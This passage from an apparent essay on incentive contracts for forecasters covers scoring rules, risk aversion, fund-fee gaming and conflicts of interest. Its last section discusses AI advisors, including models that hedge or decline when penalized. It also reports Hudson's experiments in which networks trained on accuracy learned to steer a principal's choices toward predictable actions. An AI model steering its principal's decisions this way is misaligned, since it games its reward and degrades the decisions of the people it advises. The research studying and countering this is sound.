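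If risk aversion explains all the shading, the reports also give an estimate of the risk premium on honesty. With exponential utility, the reports for a 90% chance imply a risk-aversion coefficient of about 0.09 per dollar in the $9 group and 0.05 in the $88 group. Someone who believed 75% and reported it would have borne a risk premium of about 18 cents in the $9 group and about $11 in the $88 group, roughly sixty times as much for ten times the pay. In the $88 group, her honest report would have paid $71 on average, worth about $60 to her after the risk premium, so she would have preferred to report 50%, which pays $66 for certain.

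Armantier and Treich prove that smaller payments reduce shading only if people become more averse to risking a given fraction of their pay as the pay grows. If people become less averse, smaller payments increase shading. The participants in their study became more averse as the pay grew.

The $11 is probably an overestimate, because some of the shading had another source. Participants also judged events whose probabilities were the same but harder to work out, such as the sum of the dice falling within a certain range. In the $9 group, the curve for these events gives a report of 76% for a 90% chance, compared with 84% for the simple events. Someone who maximises expected utility and can do the arithmetic would give the same report for both, however risk-averse she is. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat a probability they can't easily calculate as if it were unknown, and dislike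 betting on it. If so, shading could be worse in real forecasting, where probabilities are much harder to work out.

The experiment also concentrated the risk by paying for only one event. Spreading the same $88 over 30 independent events, each with a 75% chance, would have cut the premium from $11 to about 30 cents, because good and bad luck would mostly have cancelled out. A forecaster paid on hundreds of questions therefore bears little of this risk, but the energy company's advisor bears much more because the company builds only one plant.

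### Advisors with an interest in the event

The bonus groups represent advisors who already stand to gain from the event. A cautious person who will be better off if the event happens wants more money in case it doesn't, and she can get it by reporting a lower probability. With an $18 bonus, the report for a 90% chance fell from 84% to 74%. The effect was weaker than Armantier and Treich's theory predicted. In their theory, a bonus that large makes risk-averse people understate every probability, but the group still overstated those below about 39%.

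An advisor who owns shares in a solar company might therefore understate solar's chance of success, even if she wants the company to build it. The participants couldn't influence the dice or anyone's decision, so the experiment measures only their wish for insurance. A real advisor might also want to influence the decision, which could lead her to overstate that chance instead.

A side bet can distort advice more, at least in theory. Suppose the advisor can also bet on the event at even odds. Both the score and the bet let her give up money in one outcome to gain money in the other. Under the quadratic rule, raising a report of r slightly gains her (1 − r)/r dollars if the event happens for each dollar it costs her if it doesn't. The bet gains her one dollar for each dollar lost. If she bets some but not all of what she can, she will adjust her report until the two rates are equal, which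 happens at 50%. Her belief then affects only the size of her bet. An advisor as risk-averse as the $9 group appeared to be would report 50% for any belief between 50% and 69%.

The participants hedged only partly. Those who could bet reported less extreme probabilities and bet more on likely events, but their reports still rose with the true probability. They also bet some money on unlikely events and held some back on likely ones, which the theory doesn't predict. A principal who can't see an advisor's other investments can't tell how much of a forecast's caution comes from hedging.

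### Correcting the reports afterwards

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) keep the quadratic rule and correct people's reports. They first ask each person about events with known probabilities to find out how far her reports differ from those probabilities. If she reports 84% for a 90% chance, they treat a later report of 84% as a belief of 90%.

The correction works only if she shades both kinds of report in the same way. Hossain and Okui (2009) point out in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* that her attitudes may change between the two tasks. For Armantier and Treich's harder events, for example, a correction based on the $9 group's simple events would turn the report of 76% into 83%, which removes only half of the error. Armantier and Treich also doubt that the method can be extended to people who have a stake in the event or can hedge.

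The principal could instead adjust the payments to the advisor's utility function in advance. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that this fails if the advisor also misweights probabilities. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones. If the advisor does this, she reports the weight instead of her belief, even when the payments perfectly offset the curvature of her utility. Under one standard weighting formula, a belief of 75% becomes a report of about 57%. Carvalho also shows how to recover the belief from the report, but the principal has to measure the advisor's weights first.

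### Do lotteries make people honest?

Paying advisors in chances of a prize should keep them honest without any of these measurements. But when Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) tested this kind of payment in the laboratory, it failed to make participants risk-neutral and did much worse than money, according to Hossain and Okui.

Hossain and Okui then ran their own test with 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student learned how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour. After ten unpaid practice rounds, each played one paid round under a lottery and one under the quadratic rule. The lottery either added 600 yen to the student's earnings or deducted 200 yen, a difference of about $10. Payments under the quadratic rule fell within the same range, and an honest report earned the same on average under both.

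Reports were closer to the true probability under the lottery than under the other rule. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong used ten analysts' forecasts to estimate a company's earnings, and the two rules did equally well. This fits the theory, because a risk-averse person has no reason to move an estimate of an average up or down when errors in either direction are equally likely.

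Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite Harrison and Phillips (2014) as further evidence that the lottery works better than the quadratic rule. But the lottery can still produce many false reports. Danz and colleagues told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that the computer had selected a red urn, and asked them to report it back. A better report gave a better chance of winning $8. All the students were told that honesty would maximise that chance, but some groups were told more than others about how the payment worked.

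| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Each group had about 60 people and played ten rounds. In the first group, 85% of participants gave at least one false report, and the average false report was 17 percentage points from the truth. When the true chance wasn't 50%, more false reports erred towards 50% than towards the nearest extreme. In another group, participants learned about their chances only from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

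The payments make reports near 50% attractive. If the true chance of red is 80%, changing an honest report to 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The gain looks larger than the loss unless the participant remembers that red is four times as likely. On average, the change lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. One student explained in a survey that she was risk-averse and had mostly stayed near 50% because it gave her a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

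When Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting task and asked people only to choose between the pairs of chances, most still didn't choose the best one. But risk attitudes, measured separately, did not predict who would shade their reports towards the middle. Reports move that way even under a rule that should make risk aversion irrelevant, so the same pattern under the quadratic rule is weak evidence of risk aversion. This doubt also applies to the Ouagadougou results, because people playing for a month's salary may have studied the payment table more closely than those playing for $9 or for nothing, and been drawn to its safer-looking rows.

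Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the Pittsburgh data in their *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Since they used the original participants' answers, they could check the analysis but not whether other people would behave the same way. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the lottery and a related method with simple unpaid questions online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, reports that the methods' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, so it is still unsettled whether paying nothing is better.

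Keeping the payment formula vague worked in Pittsburgh with students playing for $8, only one of whom asked to see the details afterwards. A principal may not be able to do the same with a professional advisor, who would expect to read the formula in her contract.

### What people demand before accepting risk

All these experiments measure what people report after they have agreed to take part. Evidence on what it takes to make them agree comes mainly from research on ordinary employment contracts. Under standard theory, when luck affects results more, an employer should rely less on performance pay and offer a higher fixed wage. Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) note in *Against the Odds!* that evidence for this trade-off has been surprisingly scarce.

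They give several reasons why field data are hard to interpret. Firms differ in how much they delegate, in what their managers know and in unwritten incentives. For example, a firm in an unpredictable market may leave more decisions to its managers and tie their pay more closely to results to keep them careful. This could hide any reduction in performance pay made to protect them from risk. People who like risk may also be more likely to become executives.

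Earlier laboratory results were also mixed. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González found that principals cut performance pay by only 8.1% and raised fixed pay when luck had more influence on output. Workers produced substantially more despite the weaker incentive, perhaps to make up for possible bad luck. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2020) found a cut of 12.7%, though theory predicted a cut of one third. Dohmen and colleagues (2021) found that workers exposed to more risk did not ask for weaker performance pay.

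The 2023 experiment removed the employer and the work, leaving only the decision to accept a contract. Corgnet and colleagues recruited 237 people from a participant pool in France and asked each to compare a guaranteed €10 with 30 risky contracts. One contract paid €2.80 or €7.00 with equal chances, plus a fixed sum. Participants stated the smallest fixed sum for which they would choose the contract over the €10. A risk-neutral person would ask for €5.10. A riskier version paid €2.10 or €7.70, which have the same average.

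People asked for more fixed pay under the riskier version in 50% of the comparisons, the same in 31% and less in 20%. The average request was higher under the riskier version for every pair of contracts tested. Some choices were risk-seeking, meaning that people accepted less than the risk-neutral amount for the safer version. Under standard theory, they should have accepted even less when the risk grew. Surprisingly, they asked for more in 60% of these cases, compared with 51% of the cases where people had been risk-averse.

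Corgnet and colleagues explain this by assuming that people misweight probabilities and also value each extra euro less than the one before. Someone who gives too much weight to a small chance of a large payment may like a modest gamble. As the gamble grows, the extra euros in the good outcome matter less to her and the losses in the bad outcome matter more.

Mistakes probably inflate the 60% figure. A person who accidentally asks for too little on the safer contract counts as risk-seeking, and she will probably ask for more on the riskier one even if her preferences are ordinary. The averages are more convincing because such mistakes mostly cancel out across 237 people. Participants were risk-seeking on average for three of the safer contracts, yet they still asked for more when the risk grew. An advisor who seems comfortable with a small scored fee may therefore need extra pay to accept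 a large one.

González-Jiménez (2024) views risk more favourably. In his model, adding risk to a contract can motivate people who misjudge probabilities to work harder without raising their average pay. For example, a small chance of a large bonus could motivate someone who overestimates that chance. But the principal would be relying on the advisor's poor judgement of probabilities, which is undesirable in a forecaster.

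None of these small-stakes results can simply be scaled up, so a company offering a fee of $50,000 can't learn much about its advisor's caution from students playing for $9. When Corgnet and colleagues fit exponential utility to their participants' choices, the average coefficient is about 0.38 per euro. Taken literally, that coefficient means a person would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing €2, however much she might win. The coefficients from Ouagadougou are smaller but still hundreds of times the 0.0001 per dollar used in earlier examples.

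### An experiment with a way out

A better test would let advisors choose between scored pay and a flat fee. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by Danz and colleagues, distinguishes tests of behaviour within a mechanism from more direct tests, and offering this choice would be a direct test. The market on 41 replications came closest to measuring participation, but it couldn't show why people dropped out.

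The experimenter would give each participant private evidence that implies a 75% chance, then ask for the lowest flat fee the participant would accept instead of being scored on a forecast. The experimenter would then draw a fee at random. Participants would receive that fee if it was at least as high as their answer, and otherwise they would make a scored forecast. Because some of the fees would be very low, even cautious people would often make forecasts, and the experimenter could compare those forecasts with the fees they had asked for.

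Each participant would be randomly assigned to one of three contracts. Under the first, she would choose her own report and receive a quadratic score. Under the second, a computer would report her 75%, so she would face the same risk as an honest forecaster but could not shade the report. The third would pay by lottery. Each contract would need one version with small payments and another with payments worth about a month's income, and some of the participants should be professional analysts.

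The table shows the lowest fee, as a percentage of the top payment, that participants should accept if they are as risk-averse as the Ouagadougou reports imply.

| Contract | Top payment of $9 | Top payment of $88 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score, own report | 80% | 77% |
| Quadratic score, computer reports 75% | 79% | 69% |
| Lottery, honest report | 74% | 37% |
| Any of the three, if risk doesn't matter | 81% | 81% |

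At the smaller stakes, the two quadratic contracts would be almost impossible to tell apart. At the larger stakes, people who couldn't shade should accept a fee about $7 lower than the fee accepted by people who could, and many of those on the lottery contract should give it up for less than half the top payment. If people instead refused to give up any of the three contracts for less than about 81% of the top payment, something other than risk aversion would have to explain the shading in Ouagadougou, and honest advisors would need little or no extra pay for the risk.

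## Whether pay that keeps out unskilled advisors also keeps out honest ones

Extra pay for risk attracts honest advisors, but it also attracts people who know nothing. The company could try to keep out the unskilled by penalizing bad advice. But honest advisors are sometimes wrong, so a penalty large enough to deter the unskilled may also deter honest advisors. Economists have studied this problem mostly in investment funds, where the advisor manages the money herself and investors can see a record of her returns.

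### Beating the market without skill

Suppose the market index stays flat, and a manager with no idea how to beat it has $100 million of other people's money. He sells options that will pay out $105 million in total if some unlikely event happens within the year. The event has a probability of 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%, so a fair price for the options is $5 million. He now holds $105 million, exactly enough to cover the payout. With probability 1/1.05 the event doesn't happen and he reports a gain of 5%. Otherwise his investors lose everything. His average gain is zero, but by repeating this each year he has a 61% chance of beating the market by 5% a year for ten years in a row.

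Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, describe a manager with $100 million who collects $11 million by selling options that pay out if an event with a 10% chance happens, then puts $110 million into Treasury bills. If the event doesn't happen, the fund earns about 15% before fees and he makes more than $3 million. He has nearly a 60% chance of lasting the fund's full five years. He needn't break any law, because he can always argue that he judged the odds differently from the market.

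Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, prove that managers without skill can exploit any pay scheme meant to reward superior returns and collect a sizable share of the fees intended for skilled managers. They find that this share remains substantial when investors postpone bonuses, claw them back after losses or impose penalties. They conclude that no scheme based only on past returns can separate the skilled from the unskilled.

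Postponing the bonus can even help the faker. In *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, Young (2008) considers a manager who receives 20% of the fund's total gain over the market after ten years, provided the fund hasn't crashed. The table applies this rule to the $100 million fund for different waiting periods.

| Years before the bonus | Chance of no crash | Bonus if no crash | Faker's average bonus |
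|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | $5.5 million | $4.3 million |
| 10 | 61% | $12.6 million | $7.7 million |
| 20 | 38% | $33.1 million | $12.5 million |

Postponing the bonus makes a crash before payment more likely, but the bonus grows faster than the chance of collecting it shrinks. Clawing back yearly bonuses after a crash has much the same effect. According to Foster and Young's *The Not-So-Real-McCoy* (2008), requiring the manager to invest his own money in the fund doesn't work either. His stake is another fair gamble, which costs a risk-neutral person nothing on average.

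### What a penalty costs a skilled manager

Investors could instead demand a deposit and keep it if the fund crashes. With the ten-year bonus, a deposit of $20 million is just enough to remove the faker's average profit, because he has a 61% chance of winning $12.6 million and a 39% chance of losing $20 million.

A skilled manager who can earn an extra 5% a year must deposit the same $20 million. If the deposit earns only the market return for ten years, she gives up the extra $12.6 million she could have made by investing it herself. This equals her bonus, so she has no reason to run the fund. With a smaller deposit, both managers profit on average, and the unskilled manager's average profit is always 61% of hers.

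This calculation assumes that she has $20 million and could earn the same return on it privately. If her strategy worked only with the fund's contacts or size, the deposit would cost her less. Investors wouldn't need a deposit if they could make a manager pay after a crash, but few people could pay a fifth of a $100 million loss.

The skilled manager in this example never has a bad year. Suppose a more realistic manager beats the market by $5 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. She receives 20% of any gain relative to the market and pays 20% of any shortfall, so her pay averages $1 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million. If the results are normally distributed, she refuses the contract once her risk aversion θ exceeds 0.0000005 per dollar. A person with that θ would pay about $240,000 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $1 million. That much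 caution is quite plausible for someone with a few million dollars.

If she were twice that cautious, she would need a fixed fee of $1 million a year to accept. But an unskilled manager could take the same contract, put all the money into the index and collect the fee without any risk. To keep him out, the investors would have to refuse to pay her for the risk she bears.

Career concerns, as well as bonuses, can lead unskilled managers to gamble. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) describes a model by Dasgupta and Prat in which these concerns can push unskilled fund managers to trade just to stand out, even if that means taking unnecessary risks.

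### Looking at positions as well as returns

Foster and Young's impossibility result applies to investors who see only returns. If they could also see the fund's positions and strategies, they would notice that it had sold $105 million of options on a crash. Foster and Young propose that hedge funds register as soon as they start, report their returns regularly and tell investors how much they could lose. A manager could also guarantee that losses won't exceed a set level, much as a car maker offers a warranty.

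The energy company could likewise ask its advisor for her data and calculations as well as her forecast. This would expose an advisor who had done no work and would add no risk for an honest one. But the company would need to understand the analysis well enough to judge it, and it hired an advisor partly because it lacked that expertise. A fund manager also has reason to object, because anyone who sees her positions may be able to copy them.

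### Approaching a fair share over many decisions

Chassang (2013), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, is more optimistic about what investors can do with returns alone. He starts from a simple contract that would work if the advisor could pay for losses. After each decision, she receives a fraction α of any gain over what a default choice would have earned, and pays the same fraction of any shortfall. An advisor without skill can't expect to make money this way.

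An advisor who takes a share α of the gains and losses from her advice chooses the research that maximises αG − c, where G is the total gain and c is the cost of her research. The principal keeps (1 − α)G, which is at least 1 − α times the largest net gain available if research cost 1/α times as much. With α = 0.2, the principal gets at least four fifths of the largest net gain available if research cost five times its true price. This guarantee holds whatever the advisor knows and however returns behave, but the advisor has to be able to pay 20% of any loss.

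Chassang then imitates this contract under limited liability. The principal keeps two running accounts:

- A is the advisor's overpayment, meaning her pay so far minus α times the gain on money that followed her advice.
- B is her missed pay, meaning α times what the rest of the money would have gained by following her advice, counted from whichever past date makes the total largest.

While A is zero or less, all the money is invested as she advises, and she receives α times any gain. After a loss she pays nothing, but A rises. While A is positive, she receives no pay, and only a share B/(A + B) of the money is invested as she advises.

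That share keeps both accounts small. If her advice would gain x on the full sum, A falls by αxB/(A + B) and B rises by αxA/(A + B). The two changes cancel when each is multiplied by the size of its account, so A² + B² can grow by at most (αd)² per decision, where d is the most that one decision can gain or lose. After T decisions, neither account can exceed αd√T, so the average error per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

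The time needed can be very long. Suppose research is free, good advice gains 1 per decision on average, and no decision gains or loses more than 5. With α = 0.2, the full-liability contract gives the principal an average of 0.80 per decision. Under limited liability, the bounds on the two accounts guarantee the principal the following:

| Number of decisions | Guaranteed average gain per decision |
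|---|---|
| 100 | None |
| 400 | 0.34 |
| 2,500 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 |

These are worst cases, and the usual result could be much better. But the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the ratio of d to the average gain. If a fund's largest daily swing is 100 times its average daily gain, it needs 400 times as many decisions as the table shows. The energy company gets no protection because it is building only one plant.

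The scheme also doesn't stop the options trick at first. Suppose investors give the faker a fresh $100 million each year until a crash, after which he leaves. He earns $1 million in each year without a crash, for an expected total of $7.7 million over ten years. A skilled manager with the same apparent returns earns $10 million. Over a hundred years, the totals are about $20 million for the faker and $100 million for the skilled manager. Chassang's result is compatible with Foster and Young's because his scheme only makes the faker's income small relative to what a skilled manager earns over a long career.

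An honest advisor never has to put in her own money, but one unlucky decision can stop her pay for a long time. If her first recommendation loses 5 and each later one gains 1, she works for eleven decisions without pay. At first the principal commits no money on her advice, and she has to win back trust with recommendations that are tracked but not followed. Chassang's model assumes that the advisor is risk-neutral and can wait. A cautious advisor with bills to pay may turn down the job or quit after the first loss, even though her advice is good.

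### Taking part when the decision affects the advisor

So far the advisor's alternative to advising has been a job elsewhere. If she cares about the decision, the value of declining to advise also depends on what the principal would do without her advice. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* sets out two participation conditions for this case.

In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback. Suppose the kickback is $1,000, the mayor knows about it, and the mayor will use the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%. Paying the forecaster by an ordinary accuracy score might not stop her from exaggerating the chance of rain. The mayor also has to cancel the forecaster's interest in the hall, for instance by paying her $2,500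 if it rains and deducting $1,000 if the ceremony is in the hall. Including the kickback, the forecaster then gets $2,500 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, whatever she reports.

This contract meets what Boutilier calls weak participation, which requires that the mayor's average payment to an honest forecaster never be negative. But suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 20%. If she says so, the mayor uses the park and she receives $500 on average. If she expects the mayor to choose the hall without her forecast, she expects to get $1,000 by saying nothing, so she will keep quiet.

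Strong participation rules this out by requiring that an honest forecaster be at least as well off as she would be under her favourite decision. She then has no reason to stay away, whatever she thinks the mayor would do without her. The cheapest contract of this kind pays her $1,000 whenever her forecast leads the mayor to hold the ceremony in the park. At a 20% chance of rain, this costs the mayor $500 more than the first contract. At an 80% chance, it costs nothing, while the first contract costs $1,000 on average.

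Strong participation can require the principal to pay as much as the largest difference any two decisions could make to the advisor. Boutilier points out that the full amount is necessary only when the advisor's interests directly conflict with the principal's. He recommends choosing advisors whose interests match the principal's, advisors with little at stake, or employees whom the principal can require to give a forecast.

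Both conditions concern average payments, so neither guarantees that a cautious advisor will take part. Under the first contract, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at exactly 40% gains $1,500 or loses $1,000, an average of zero. If she expects the mayor to use the hall anyway, any risk aversion will make her decline. The $1,000 payment for the park carries no such risk, but it gives her no reason to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance. If the mayor adds an accuracy score to get her exact estimate, her pay becomes risky again.

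The mayor may also misjudge the kickback. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows each of the forecaster's possible benefits to within δ, the forecaster can't gain more than 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the mayor always uses the same point in her range of estimates, such as the middle. Under that lower limit, with a Brier score worth $10,000 and δ = $100, a forecaster whose report is d away from her true estimate expects to lose $10,000d², so she won't move it by more than 0.1. Her lie can change the decision only when the chance of rain is near 40%, where the mayor loses little by choosing wrongly.

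### Outbidding a briber

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes study a principal who doesn't know her advisors' interests and has a fixed budget for paying them. For example, a city asks several experts for the chance of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies, while others own land that would lose value.

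They prove that no payment rule with a finite budget can remove manipulation completely unless the city ignores the advice. If the city spends ℓ times the average reported probability, the smallest error it can guarantee is roughly proportional to

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the experts' total interest in each dollar of spending, β is the budget and n is the number of experts. Their own payment rule comes close to this limit for a family of decisions, by concentrating the reward for accuracy where a small change in the reports would affect the decision most.

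A small lie costs an expert almost nothing under a smooth scoring rule. Suppose ℓ is $100 million, the budget is $1 million, and ten experts each gain a hundredth of a cent per dollar the city spends. Under Wüthrich and colleagues' rule, each expert overstates the risk by three percentage points for a net gain of $15, and the city overspends by $3 million as a result.

A larger budget reduces the error in proportion. Adding experts reduces it only if the total conflict of interest doesn't grow with their number. If a hundred experts each had the same stake as the original ten, the city would still overspend by $3 million. A decision that jumps from one option to another is harder to protect. Wüthrich and colleagues show that the city can't guarantee an error of less than a sixteenth of the jump, however small the conflict and however large the budget.

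Bribes from outside are easier to prevent than interests the experts already have, because the briber wants to make a profit. In the model, a construction company gains a fixed amount per dollar spent on barriers and promises the experts a share of it. It has to pay them on the whole project, including the part the city would have built anyway. If the experts are paid enough for accuracy, the bribe needed to sway them exceeds the company's gain from the extra spending.

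For example, suppose the company earns 10 cents per dollar and the honest estimate of the risk is 30%. With ten experts, a budget of about $10 million is enough to make bribery not worthwhile. On average, the city would pay the experts only about $3.5 million of this, and no expert would have to pay anything. With a hundred experts, a budget of $1 million would be enough.

All these experts are risk-neutral. An honest expert with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar, as in earlier examples, would want to protect herself against the years without a hurricane. If she were one of ten experts and believed the hurricane risk was 30%, she would report about 19% with the $1 million budget and 6% with the $10 million budget. If all ten were like her, the larger budget would lead the city to spend $6 million on barriers instead of $30 million. A budget large enough to make bribery unprofitable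 also makes honest reporting riskier, and with cautious experts it can do more damage than the original conflict of interest.

### How many funds charge such fees

Investment funds show which contracts managers accept in practice. US law has generally banned advisors from charging a share of a client's gains since 1940. The SEC, the country's securities regulator, recalled in 2011 that Congress regarded such fees as "heads I win, tails you lose" arrangements. In 1970 Congress allowed an exception for the symmetric fulcrum fees described earlier (OpenJurist, *15 USC 80b5*).

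Mutual funds have to use this symmetric form unless all their shareholders are "qualified clients", according to the ICI, the fund industry's trade association. The SEC's *Performance-Based Investment Advisory Fees* (2026) explains that the exemption is for experienced clients who can bear the risk of such fees. In March 2026 the SEC announced that it intended to require these clients to have either $1.4 million under the advisor's management, up from $1.1 million, or a net worth of $2.7 million, up from $2.2 million.

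Few American funds have chosen fulcrum fees. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2002), in *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds*, counted 108 among 6,716 stock and bond funds in 1999, or about 1.6%, although these held 10.5% of the assets. All of them limited how far the fee could move, and none let the total fee fall below zero. In a typical design, a manager charges 1% of assets, plus a tenth of the fund's lead over the index or minus a tenth of its shortfall. The adjustment stops growing once the gap reaches four percentage points, so her fee stays between 0.6% and 1.4%.

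European funds can charge fees that rise when they perform well but don't fall when they perform badly. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026) found that 1,573 of 18,583 funds in several European countries and offshore centres charged performance fees between 2001 and 2010. About three quarters of these, or about 6% of all the funds, had to beat a risky benchmark to earn the fee. Trustnet, a British investment site, reports similar figures from a study by Servaes and Sigurdsson. More than 7% of the funds in that study charged performance fees, 70% of those measured performance against a benchmark, and the median fee was about 20% of the excess return.

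### Why managers might avoid symmetric fees

If managers accept benchmark-linked fees that give them a share of gains but avoid those that also give them a share of losses, the reason could be risk aversion or just that the first kind pays more. Suppose a fund with no skill matches its benchmark on average, with a standard deviation of 5% a year. A fee of 20% of its gains over the benchmark, with no share of the losses, is worth 0.4% of assets a year. If the manager also bears 20% of the losses, the fee is worth nothing on average, so even a risk-neutral manager would prefer the one-sided fee.

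A manager may also reject a symmetric fee because she expects to lag behind the index, and investors want the fee to keep such managers out. Elton and colleagues found that American funds with incentive fees picked stocks well, which suggests that the fees attract some skill. These funds also took more risk than other funds and increased it after poor results. But the incentive part of the fee averaged slightly below zero across all funds and years. Any extra pay for the risk had to come from the fixed fee or from the new money that such funds attracted.

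New money from investors is a form of performance pay, since investors move towards successful funds. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino find that funds whose investors respond more strongly to performance are slightly less likely to tie their fees to a benchmark. Their managers may see little need for a second reward. Funds with riskier strategies are more likely to charge performance fees, the opposite of what simple risk aversion predicts. But the European fees don't penalise managers for losses, so greater uncertainty makes the fees more valuable to them. More skilled managers in the benchmark-linked funds tend to receive higher base fees, which suggests that funds reward skill largely through the part of pay that doesn't depend on luck.

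There are also practical objections to fulcrum fees. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) blames "serious and complex logistical difficulties" for the small number of funds that use them. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Fulcrum Fees Are an Outdated Fix for a Modern Problem, say Lawyers* (2019), the firm's lawyers also argue that other fee designs would help managers control their own risk. InvestmentNews describes a fund that planned to replace a fee of between 0.5% and 3% with a fixed 1.75%, the midpoint. Its managers said they loved performance fees, but the financial advisers who recommended the fund to clients found the fee complicated and unpredictable.

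The chairwoman of Fidelity International said in 2017 that fulcrum fees "should be used more widely". Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, who quote her, theorize that managers need no extra pay for benchmark risk.

### Data that could identify risk aversion

Existing studies use data on the fees that funds adopted, but separating these explanations requires data on the contracts that managers refused. An investor with many similar accounts could offer managers symmetric fees at different rates, such as 10% or 20% of the lead over the benchmark, and ask what fixed fee they would need to accept each one. Their answers should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

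| Reason for reluctance | Extra fixed fee when the rate doubles |
|---|---|
| Administrative cost or complexity | Stays the same |
| Manager expects to lag behind the benchmark | Doubles |
| Manager gives up a one-sided fee at the same rate | Doubles |
| Risk aversion | Roughly quadruples, for small risks |

The investor would also need to know how much of the fee goes to the person making the decisions. Elton and colleagues note that a fund may charge its investors a fixed fee while paying its portfolio manager based on results. A large company with many funds can spread the risk, so caution should matter most at small firms whose owners manage the money themselves. Comparing funds closed to new investors with open ones would help show whether the prospect of new money is replacing explicit performance pay.

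The investor should also track the later returns, before fees, of the managers who refuse the contract. If these managers beat their benchmarks, the contract has driven away skilled people, and their answers about the fixed fee would indicate whether they refused because of the risk. If they lag behind their benchmarks, the contract has kept out unskilled managers, as intended.

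## Whether AI advisors bear the same burden

Unlike a fund manager, who can turn down a risky contract, a language model can't refuse its training. Developers train a model to give advice using a reward, a number that the training program uses to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The model never spends this reward, so it has no obvious need for a risk premium. Risk can still cause three problems. Rewards that depend on luck make training slower and less stable. Training may also leave the model with a general preference for safe or risky answers. And a model penalized for mistakes may hedge or decline to answer, much as a cautious person might decline a risky contract.

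### Why luck slows training

Suppose the energy company trains a model on many similar decisions, building the less promising plant 1% of the time and multiplying the score for its forecast by 100. A hundred trials then give an average of one scored forecast for that plant. About 37% of such batches contain none, so the model learns nothing about the plant from them. About 26% contain two or more, which makes the adjustment at least twice its average size. To reach a given precision, the developer needs roughly a hundred times as many trials as it would if it always built that plant, even if the model has no attitude to risk. As Hudson puts it, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

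In one common training method, the model tries slightly different reports, and the program adjusts it towards each report in proportion to the reward. An honest report of 0.75 under the quadratic rule earns 93.75 or 43.75, depending on the outcome, so the program pushes the model strongly towards whatever report it tried. Dividing every reward by 100 doesn't help much, because it has the same effect as making every adjustment 100 times smaller. Subtracting a constant can help a lot, although adding a fixed fee to a human advisor's pay leaves her risk unchanged. If the developer subtracts the average reward of 81.25, the average adjustment stays the same, but the variance of the adjustments falls by a factor of about 15.

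A developer who knows what every option would have produced can avoid the random draw. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that scoring a model directly against known answers reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the sampling noise. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers it tries, is the right tool when the developer sees only the result of the chosen action. For example, if the model sends a message to the wrong department, the developer learns that the choice was wrong but not which department was right.

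### Learning to steer, and learning not to

In December 2024, Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. Each network used eight variables describing the situation to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated principal favoured the actions with the highest predicted value. Training accounted for how each forecast would change the principal's choice, so it directly rewarded steering that choice.

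Hudson compared ordinary accuracy scores with two zero-sum versions. The "exact" version scored a network against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts, then scored them against each other. Under ordinary scores, the networks became very accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving early. Under either zero-sum version, accuracy across all eight actions and the principal's results kept improving.

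In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Removing the reward for steering made them steer less, and the exact version worked about equally well. Scoring two different forecasts against each other reduced steering faster and further, perhaps because the principal then tried a wider range of actions.

The exact version also shows why risk in pay and noise in training are different problems. The network and its frozen copy make identical forecasts, so they always tie and the network's reward is zero whatever happens. But the program still adjusts the network based on how a slightly different forecast would have scored against the frozen copy. If it estimates this from a single random outcome, the adjustment is as noisy as under an ordinary score.

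Hudson wanted to extend the results to more complex environments and to advisors with different information. The later experiments with Sosis and Petrov tested competition over which details to report, not this training method.

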